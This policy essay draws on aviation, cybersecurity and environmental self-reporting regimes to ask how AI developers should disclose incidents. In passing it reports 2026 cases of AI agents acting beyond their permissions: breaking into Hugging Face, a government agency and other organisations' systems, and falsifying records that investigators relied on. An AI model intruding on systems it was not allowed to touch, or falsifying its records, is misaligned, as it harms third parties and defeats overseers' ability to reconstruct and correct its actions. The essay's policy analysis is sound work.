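*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting systems not run by a regulator. It deserves the praise, but people who compare it with AI reporting often overlook who files the reports. NASA stated in a 2025 filing that they come from individuals "and not business entities". A pilot who reports a mistake usually worries about losing a licence, and would probably die in the crash that the report might prevent. A company like OpenAI designs the system, holds the records and sells the product, so it resembles an aircraft manufacturer.

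Engineers, contractors and outside testers are the people in AI who most resemble pilots and mechanics. For example, the on-call staff at OpenAI who saw agents scanning the research network in June 2026 could have used a confidential reporting system like ASRS. United's internal programme and OpenAI's internal alarms had the same weakness, because both left the information inside the company. NASA's paper on confidential reporting warns that companies may also be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

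Removing names would protect a manufacturer much less than it protects an individual reporter. A report about a fault in the 737's flight controls would identify Boeing even if NASA deleted every name in it. Frontier AI developers could be similarly easy to identify because there are only a few of them.

Aviation companies have to report their own apparent violations directly to the regulator if they want to disclose them. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) covers airlines and manufacturers, and FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) is specifically for companies that design and build aircraft. To receive lenient treatment, a company generally has to report a violation before the FAA finds out and then fix the cause. Leniency is less certain for companies than for pilots, because the FAA can refuse it if it doubts that the company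 is qualified to operate, as AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* explains.

A US regulation, 14 CFR 21.3, also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any failure, malfunction or defect that they determine has caused one of 13 listed events, such as an engine failure or interference with normal control of the aircraft. They must also report a defect in a product that has left the factory if they determine that it could cause one of these events. The 24-hour deadline starts only when the manufacturer has made that determination.

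| Reporting channel | Who reports | Deadline | First recipient | Protection from penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Mainly pilots, controllers and other staff | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver | NASA | Yes, with exceptions |
| US accident notification | Aircraft operators | Immediately | NTSB | No waiver |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Staff, then their employers | 72 hours for each | Usually the employer | Yes, with exceptions |
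| 14 CFR 21.3 | Manufacturers and other design or production approval holders | 24 hours from the company's determination | FAA | No waiver |

### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a manufacturer's duty to report can fail to catch serious problems. The plane's new software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Wrong readings from that sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

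Boeing had seen signs of trouble with the 737 MAX years before the first crash. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. An investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had not told the FAA. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's sensors gave different readings didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing decided that this did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later update. It told the FAA and airlines only after the first crash.

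In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. They had concealed that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the manuals for US airlines did not mention it. The government prosecuted only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training requirements, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

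The reporting regulation was poorly suited to this problem because it relies on the manufacturer to recognise a dangerous defect, and Boeing had reasons not to. Before October 2018, MCAS had caused no accident in service, and Boeing had judged the missing alert harmless. California's SB 53 relies on the developer's judgement in much the same way.

Most pilots could not report concerns about Boeing's MCAS software because they did not know it existed. After the Lion Air crash, once Boeing had told airlines about the software, a MAX captain complained to ASRS about how little the manual explained. The evening before the crash, a different Lion Air crew experienced the same fault in the same plane and landed safely, but their written report left out some of the most important symptoms.

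The MAX is an extreme case and doesn't show how often manufacturers hide defects, and many report faults routinely. But it is strong evidence against assuming that a company will be candid just because a crash would be disastrous for its business. Congress seems to have agreed. In December 2020 it passed a law requiring manufacturers of large aircraft to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input.

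### How well aviation's system would fit AI

Aviation's reporting depends partly on independent investigators, and AI has no equivalent. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the chairwoman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes its mandate from Congress to establish the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no rules of its own to defend and can openly criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It named the FAA's failures as part of the probable cause of the Washington collision. In September 2026, it publicly rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to the board's recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, 2026).

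By contrast, METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face intrusion only on terms set by OpenAI. The European Commission can demand answers from developers, but it can also fine them, so a company it questions has more reason to be guarded than a witness helping the NTSB.

Airlines also share a commercial interest in safety. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and many airlines fly the same planes, so when one reports a fault, the others benefit. AI developers share some of this interest. Anthropic's warning about Irregular's test environment probably helped its competitors. But an incident report can also reveal a developer's research methods or how capable its next model is. And many of the victims of AI incidents in 2026 were outsiders, such as Services Australia, while the people most at risk in a plane are the airline's own customers and crew.

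Investigators are further from agreeing on the causes of AI incidents than on the causes of plane crashes. Aviation has flight recorders, standard terms and decades of practice at investigating crashes. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts about reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. They found no reporting standard for these incidents and no settled view of what the reports should achieve, such as reproducing an incident or providing evidence for a court. Because an agent acts through a long series of steps, investigators may need its messages, its memory and a record of every tool it used. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for six months, and that a slow attack may go unnoticed for longer than that.

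Even complete logs might not show why an AI incident happened. OpenAI and its outside investigators disagreed about why the agents went to Hugging Face, and the agents had falsified some of the records. Flight recorders can fail, but they have no motive to mislead investigators.

Aviation can also compare accidents with the amount of flying. GAJSC (2025), a US safety committee for general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying, estimated 0.60 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. AI developers have the records to calculate a similar rate, as Anthropic did when it compared its break-ins with its total number of test runs. Choosing a unit is difficult because runs can last from a minute to several days, and only some have internet access. Hours of agent activity with internet access would be a reasonable start, and a developer could publish that total without revealing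 much about its research.

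## What have disclosure rules achieved in cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity resembles AI more closely than aviation does, because the party with something to disclose is usually a company, and hostile readers may use what it publishes. Cybersecurity disclosures cover both vulnerabilities and breaches. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as the bugs in JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026. A breach occurs when someone gains unauthorized access, as the agents did at Hugging Face. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* makes a similar distinction between AI issues and AI incidents. People mostly disclose vulnerabilities by custom, while laws in many places require companies to disclose breaches.

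### How researchers disclose flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually follows a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and releases it to customers. Then the vendor, the researcher or both publish the details. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the vendors at once. OpenAI followed roughly this routine when it reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog.

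A vendor could ignore a private report of a flaw, so researchers set deadlines after which they publish the flaw even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. The CERT Coordination Center has traditionally allowed 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

Published flaws usually get a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. The non-profit MITRE has run the catalogue since 1999 with US government money, and hundreds of companies and other organisations also assign numbers. It gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. Most vendors have no legal duty to take part, but customers' security tools search for CVE numbers, and a vendor that never issues any seems careless. In April 2025 the catalogue's funding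 came within a day of running out before the government extended the contract.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence that publication speeds up repairs. It found that once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero's own figures also suggest this effect. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and they eventually fixed 93% of those it reported between 2019 and 2021. These figures have no comparison group, though, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

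Publication also helps attackers, who can study a patch to work out what it repairs and then attack customers who haven't installed it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Project Zero responded in 2021 by usually waiting 30 days after a timely patch before publishing technical details. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without describing the flaw.

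Legislators have started to make part of this system compulsory. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.

### Laws that make companies tell their customers

In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had probably acquired their personal data without permission. It took effect in July 2003. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law, and by 2018 all 50 did. The laws were supposed to reduce identity theft because people who were notified could watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and companies would improve their security to avoid having to notify anyone.

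States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, which allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) to estimate the laws' effect in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* They used identity theft reports that victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and compared the change in each state after it adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. This removes fixed differences between states and national trends that affect every state equally. They also controlled for unemployment, income, population and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

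The comparison would mislead if states had adopted laws because identity theft was rising there. Romanosky and colleagues checked this in the working version of their paper and found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner or pass them faster. The timing of the laws seems to have been fairly haphazard. Joe Simitian, a sponsor of California's law, credited its passage to, among other things, a spelling error and "an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

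The size of the effect is less certain. The working version estimated a fall of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. At the average loss per victim, that would save about $87 million a year, with a range of $25 million to $150 million. Measuring thefts per person gave a smaller fall of about 4%, which was only marginally significant. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier draft, using data up to 2007, found a fall of 2%. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes that draft's conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant.

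The 6% figure is the fall in all reported identity theft, because the Federal Trade Commission's data did not separate thefts caused by breaches from those with other causes, such as a stolen wallet. Breaches caused up to 35% of the cases with a known cause. If that share held for all cases, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean that the laws had prevented about 17% of the thefts that breaches caused. That would be a large effect for notification letters, since many recipients don't act on them. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored such letters, and fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

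Later research supports a modest effect at best, and one that depends on what the law requires.

| Research | Years | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | Identity theft fell by about 6% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | No change in breaches or identity theft over the whole period; identity theft fell in 2005–2010 |
| Kesari | From 2000 | Reports of identity theft fell by 3–5% under basic laws and by about 10% where companies also had to tell state regulators |

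Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, agree with Romanosky and colleagues about the early years but find that the benefit did not last. People may have stopped paying attention to breach notification letters. Comparing states with and without laws also becomes harder over time, because every state had a law by 2018.

Their result on breaches is weaker evidence than it appears. Romanosky and colleagues had warned against counting breaches, because many become known only when a law forces companies to disclose them. If a law prevents ten breaches and exposes ten that would have stayed secret, the count doesn't change. Counts of AI incidents will be hard to interpret for the same reason. Some comparisons of individual firms do find fewer breaches after a law takes effect.

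*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state that adopted a provision of these laws with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match its earlier record. The most effective provisions required companies to notify state regulators or extended the law to encrypted data, and each reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. But reports rose by 5% where the law required companies to send notices even when they had concluded that a breach posed little risk.

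Kesari calls such laws counterproductive. Another possible explanation is that letters about harmless breaches prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would raise reports without any increase in crime. Either way, the results suggest that telling a regulator as well as the victims is worthwhile, and that notices about every trivial event may do little good.

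Fear of losing customers also seems to be a weaker incentive than the laws' supporters hoped. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in a US retailer's revenue after it disclosed a large breach. TJX, the retailer behind T.J. Maxx, reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, but a year later its quarterly profits had risen by 47%, according to Romanosky and colleagues.

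### What happened to firms that hid attacks

Investors may react more strongly than shoppers, especially when a company has kept an attack secret. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed firms disclosed themselves with attacks that firms knew about but withheld until somebody else revealed them. In the month when the news came out, share values fell by about 3.6% for withheld attacks and 0.7% for disclosed ones. When a firm had kept quiet for at least 14 days, the fall was about 4.8%. The estimates are somewhat sensitive, since an earlier draft by Amir and Levi put the fall for withheld attacks at about 2.6%.

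The gap of 2.9 percentage points probably overstates the penalty for concealment, because firms choose which attacks to hide. Amir and colleagues conclude that they tend to hide the more severe ones, which would have lowered share prices further even if the firms had disclosed them. If the whole gap were a penalty, a firm would lose 0.7% by disclosing an attack and 3.6% if someone else exposed it, so it would do better to disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. But if, for example, the average withheld attack would have cost 2.5% when disclosed, the penalty for hiding it is only 1.1 points, and the firm does better to disclose only when the chance of exposure is above 2.5/3.6, or about 69%.

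The data also leave out attacks that firms withheld and nobody discovered, so these firms lost nothing from exposure. If severe attacks are harder to keep secret, the ones that surfaced are probably worse than the ones that didn't, and the data would overstate how much firms usually lose by concealing an attack.

Amir and colleagues also estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. A simplified calculation gives almost the same figure. If losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly from zero upwards and average 0.7%, the largest is about 1.4%. A manager whose firm has suffered an attack of that size must be indifferent between losing 1.4% by disclosing it and keeping quiet while investors suspect a hidden attack that would cost 3.6%. The two options are equal if investors put the chance of a hidden attack at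 1.4/3.6, or about 39%.

Amir and colleagues suggested that regulators consider stricter disclosure rules if they want investors to hear about attacks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a stricter rule five years later.

### The SEC's four-day rule

Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have generally had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company files a public notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

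The four days run from the company's decision, so an incident can stay secret for much longer, although the rule requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. Companies can also leave out technical details that would hamper their response, and the attorney general can postpone a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

Few companies have filed mandatory notices. By 21 May 2026, 29 had filed under Item 1.05, while 50 had filed voluntarily under another item for incidents they considered immaterial or had not yet assessed, according to a count by the law firm Debevoise cited in ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Most of the incidents that companies first reported voluntarily were never found to be material.

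The SEC encouraged this division. On 21 May 2024, a senior SEC official discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for incidents that were not material, as some had been doing (Debevoise, 2025). Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that 26 of the 41 companies that disclosed incidents between April 2024 and early 2025 used the voluntary item.

The medical technology company Stryker voluntarily disclosed a cybersecurity incident on 11 March 2026, saying it had "not yet determined" whether the effects were likely to be material. It described the disruption to its operations the next day but made no filing under Item 1.05, which covers material incidents, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data company sec-api.io. Voluntary disclosure lets a company inform investors early, while it is still unsure about materiality. But it also lets a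 company avoid conceding that an incident is material, and investors can't easily tell whether the company is unsure or evasive.

Critics mainly complain that the notices are vague. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave only the bare minimum of detail, and that there were far fewer filings than the rise in cyberattacks would suggest. A report by the software vendor BreachRx, cited by IT Brew (2025), found that only 48% of filings gave specific details of how the company responds to incidents. Greenberg Traurig is more positive, noting that recent filings describe the affected systems and data in more detail.

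Some vagueness is unavoidable four days after a decision, but companies must amend a notice when they learn important facts it left out. River Financial, a bank holding company, filed its first notice on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times over the next five weeks. OpenAI likewise added to its account of the Hugging Face intrusion over a similar period, though no rule required it to.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the rule has worked when combined with strong enforcement. They say disclosures have become more timely and easier to compare, and companies appear to be spending more on security. The claim about timeliness is consistent with Bloomberg Law's finding. The spending is harder to attribute to the rule, since attacks were also becoming more common.

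### What the rule means for Anthropic

Strauss and colleagues want a similar item for AI incidents. Anthropic was private when they wrote, so it did not have to file these notices, but it has had to since going public on 19 November 2026.

The SEC's rule probably would not have covered the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, even if the company had been listed then. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the reporting company's own systems or the information in them. When a Claude model breaks into another company, the systems at risk are that company's. The victim might have to file a notice if it were listed and the damage were material, but it would first have to detect the break-in, and two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not done so.

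Materiality is another obstacle because it depends on what matters to the company's investors. An incident that would ruin a small supplier may be immaterial to the large developer whose agent caused it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were already publicly traded when their models broke into other companies, but the public learned of both cases from journalists.

The SEC's rule covers some AI incidents better than California's SB 53. If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, investors would almost certainly consider that important, so Anthropic would have to disclose it even if nobody was hurt. Its definition of an incident also includes a series of related events, so a company can't avoid filing by assessing each small intrusion separately.

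The AI incident item that Strauss and colleagues propose would go further, covering events such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that force a company to compensate or assist many customers. They found 7,856 filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI, almost all about commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. But an item based on materiality would still leave out a break-in that seriously harmed an outsider but barely affected the developer's business.

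### Reports to governments

US infrastructure companies do not yet have a general duty to report cyberattacks to the federal government. Congress created one in March 2022 in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but it cannot take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November.

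Many of the companies that commented on the draft wanted it to apply to fewer businesses, cost less and fit better with other federal reporting rules. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting it with other rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Even if one of the AI bills in Congress passes in 2027, companies might not have to file reports until the 2030s if its rules take as long as CIRCIA's.

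For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from public disclosure. In November 2026, CISA introduced a form that asks about attackers' methods in standard terms, partly to help it recognise when seemingly separate incidents are connected. Companies also rely on a 2015 law that protects them from some legal liability when they share information about threats. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew the law for ten years.

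The EU has moved faster, at least in legislation. Its NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and lets companies report in stages, before they know everything. It also covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, so companies may have to report some near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

But a directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments missed the deadline of 17 October 2024 for passing them. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not passed all the laws required, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal through which companies could file reports under NIS2 and several other EU laws.

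| Rule | Status | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | In force since December 2023 | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | Investors and the public |
| CIRCIA | Final rule under White House review on 10 November 2026 | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes an incident has happened; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws, many of them late | Early warning within 24 hours of discovery, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report about a month later | National cybersecurity authorities |

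### Who has to tell the victim?

Breach notification laws require the organisation that lost the data to tell the people affected. This works when a criminal hacks a retailer, because only the retailer both knows about the breach and can be expected to admit it. In the AI incidents of 2026, the intruder was an AI system belonging to a company with complete logs and a legal department, so that company could also be expected to disclose the intrusion. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion into its systems, so it could not have told anyone.

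An AI law could therefore require prompt notice from the intruder's side, which cybersecurity laws never could. Under existing AI laws, reports mostly go to the authorities instead. Kesari's results suggest that regulators should receive reports too, but reporting to them is no substitute for telling the organisation whose server needs repairing. A sensible rule might also exclude trivial contacts, because if most of the notices OpenAI has sent concern minor events, some recipients may start to ignore them.

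### What can a developer publish safely?

Coordinated disclosure gives AI developers a good way to deal with hostile readers. They can first tell whoever can fix the problem, set a date for publication, and publish the details after the repair. Project Zero's early announcements show that developers can also inform the public while they wait. In August 2026 OpenAI could have announced, without naming the agency or describing the weakness, that its agents had entered a government website, that it was notifying the agency, and that it would publish an account by a certain date. An early announcement would also have made it harder for OpenAI to leave the agency waiting for 29 days.

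The method works less well for faults in the models themselves. JFrog could repair Artifactory by changing its code, but nobody can remove a model's tendency to cheat or break rules that way. A developer can retrain the model, filter its outputs, monitor it or restrict what it can access, but these measures usually make the behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Sometimes a developer can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but not if people have already downloaded its weights.

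A 90-day deadline makes sense when the vendor can produce a patch in that time. If no complete repair exists, publishing a reliable way to make a model misbehave could help attackers for as long as people use the model, so there is a good case for keeping the method confidential for longer. The case for announcing that the weakness exists is also stronger, because customers have to protect themselves by limiting what their agents can do. Similar models may share a weakness, so the finder may need to warn several developers, much as the CERT Coordination Center warns software vendors.

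Fixes for such faults are also difficult to verify. A tester can often confirm a software patch by repeating the attack once. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. To show with 95% confidence that retraining had lowered that rate at all, a developer would need about 70,500 similar, independent runs without a break-in. A vulnerability report for an AI model therefore needs to state how often the fault occurs and how many tests the developer ran, as well as the affected version.

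## Does voluntary disclosure weaken the case for regulation?

A reasonable objection to mandatory reporting is that it may add little if AI developers already publish their failures. The objection is weaker against other rules, such as safety standards for testing, because voluntary disclosures have supplied much of the evidence for them. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act and Senator Blunt Rochester cited disclosed incidents when they called for new rules.

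### The argument against reporting laws

The argument against regulation is that in 2026 developers voluntarily published accounts of incidents sooner and in more detail than the law required, whereas a legal duty tends to produce the shortest filing that a company's lawyers consider safe. Lawmakers also have to define incidents in advance, and AI changes so quickly that their definitions soon miss the events that matter. A company that risks a penalty for what it finds may stop looking. On this view, governments should leave voluntary disclosure alone because it already works.

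Several people and organisations have supported parts of the argument that voluntary disclosure reduces the need for regulation. OpenAI came closest to proposing that one replace the other in its August 2025 letter to California's governor, which asked the state to accept the EU's voluntary code or a federal safety agreement in place of its own requirements. The business professor Timothy Laseter warned that companies might hide problems if reporting them led automatically to punishment. The legal scholar Eric Orts argued in 1995 that laws should encourage organisations to examine themselves instead of prescribing acceptable conduct in detail. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once hoped self-policing by companies would make its formal investigations "unnecessary".

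The best voluntary disclosures have been faster and more detailed than California requires. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and Anthropic's about its three incidents both came well within the state's 15-day deadline, and OpenAI's August report was far fuller than the state's form requires. But OpenAI took 29 days to warn Services Australia, and Google disclosed nothing for about two months. A 15-day deadline covering all these events would have required those last two disclosures much sooner without affecting the two announcements.

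The comparison is also between an unusually detailed voluntary report and a legal form that requires unusually little detail. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, by contrast, are asked to report the chain of events and the root cause. In medicine, most incident information comes from mandatory reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine safety-critical industries, cites an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database, as required by law.

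There is good evidence that companies exploit loosely written duties. The same study reports that when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers, or argued that the defects had nothing to do with safety. One carmaker later issued a voluntary recall for the problem it had disputed. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

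These companies weren't volunteering the information either, so the examples favour clearer duties over no duties. Minimal filings would do harm if companies stopped publishing anything else, but there is little sign of that. Listed US companies have filed more voluntary notices of cyber incidents than mandatory ones since the SEC's four-day rule began, and OpenAI published its long report while SB 53 was in force.

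The complaint about definitions is probably the best supported. SB 53 was less than seven months old when the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside its reporting threshold, according to Cal OES. Many of the most capable models may also fall below its computing threshold. Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2025 and recommended that policymakers be able to replace a measure, as well as change its value, when it no longer serves its purpose. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to revise the reporting rules without new legislation. They add that some events will become less worth reporting once people understand them, so revision could also shorten the list of reportable events.

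Voluntary disclosure has a similar problem with definitions. OpenAI decided that its agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its own criterion for disclosure. A company can write such a criterion narrowly, or change it after an embarrassing incident, and outsiders may never see the wording.

The worry about penalties also has some basis. The brewer Coors investigated its own ethanol emissions and told Colorado what it had found. The state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered itself. Searching is expensive even without that risk. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities and interpret between 4 and 7 million measurements. A company that faces both these costs and fines for what it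 finds has good reason to search less.

But Colorado wanted to fine Coors for its emissions, and abolishing a reporting duty would not have removed that threat. AI developers could likewise be sued over break-ins whether or not they have to report them. Arnold and Llerena identify a narrower danger in the reporting laws. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it can reduce its obligations by assessing less. A duty to monitor would address this better than removing the duty to report.

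### The argument for reporting laws

Supporters of reporting laws can reply that companies that disclose voluntarily choose what to disclose. These companies also attract scrutiny that competitors avoid by staying silent, so a voluntary system puts the companies it depends on at a disadvantage.

The evidence for selective disclosure is strong. OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face omitted the number of agents involved, and its agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded staff decisions from their investigation. The pattern predates 2026. From February 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI published a series of reports on how it had stopped criminals and state-backed groups from misusing its models, and Anthropic and Google published similar ones. The Future of Life Institute, which lists these reports, found no frameworks at the same companies for reporting their own serious incidents.

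Mandatory reporting also leaves companies some choice. SB 53, for example, relies on the developer's own judgement of risk. A law limits this choice only if it defines reportable events clearly and gives somebody the power to check compliance.

Silent companies are also a problem, as Google's two months of silence showed. A law doesn't automatically expose them, especially when the reports are confidential, as in California. It does add a consequence for silence if someone discovers it, and it can add inspections that make discovery more likely.

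Arnold and Llerena predict that as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The best example is Anthropic, which searched its own records and published what it found before anyone else had noticed. In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission might open a formal investigation of Anthropic. The only other company Bloomberg named was OpenAI, although Google's and Meta's models had also broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI is a weaker example because its agents caused more incidents than any other company's agents are known to have caused, which would justify more scrutiny of any company.

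Scrutiny of candid companies is not inevitable, though. A regulator can reward them, and American environmental regulators appear to have done so.

### What happened when polluters reported themselves

In 1995 the EPA introduced its Audit Policy, partly to solve the problem that the Coors case illustrated. The policy reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds a violation through its own monitoring, discloses it within 21 days and usually corrects it within 60. The company has to disclose the violation before the agency would have found it anyway. Repeat violations are excluded, as are those that caused serious harm or might have put people in imminent danger.

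Many companies have used it. EPA (2021) counted over 10,000 organisations that disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020.

In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short examined whether these companies went on to behave better by studying facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that had disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed. Toffel and Short compared how the two groups changed after the disclosures.

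They measured environmental performance by the number of "one-time releases", meaning toxic emissions from abnormal events such as a ruptured tank. The facilities averaged 1.7 of these a year beforehand. Afterwards, those that disclosed had about 0.35 fewer a year than similar facilities that did not.

| Facilities that disclosed, compared with similar ones that did not | One-time toxic releases | Inspections |
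|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| No recent violations or enforcement actions | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| At least one recent violation or enforcement action | No clear change | No clear change |

Facilities with clean records improved and regulators inspected them less, while facilities with poor records showed no clear change in either respect. The difference between the two groups' releases was only marginally significant, so it calls for some caution. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also concluded that companies that reported themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that the lighter enforcement they received was warranted.

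This is encouraging for voluntary disclosure but doesn't prove that disclosure caused the improvement. Managers who had already decided to run a plant more carefully might have been more willing to disclose, and matching facilities on their past records cannot rule that out.

The fall in inspections is evidence against the claim that disclosing violations invites more scrutiny. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make her less suspicious of a company, while another thought that a facility with one mistake was probably making others. On average, regulators seem to have behaved more like the first inspector, at least towards facilities with clean records.

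Regulators could reward candid plants with fewer inspections only because they routinely inspected plants. AI developers in the United States face no routine government inspections, so regulators cannot offer them the same reward. Toffel and Short's evidence for voluntary disclosure also depends on mandatory reporting, because they could measure the improvement only by using the toxic release reports that federal law requires many facilities to file every year.

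*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied how regulatory pressure affected self-policing at Clean Air Act facilities from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement."

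The two findings about pressure are compatible because they concern different kinds of pressure. Close surveillance makes it harder for a company to ignore its promises, while a direct threat can make it promise whatever will end the threat. For AI, this suggests that routinely inspecting all frontier developers would support voluntary disclosure better than making demands of one company after a scandal.

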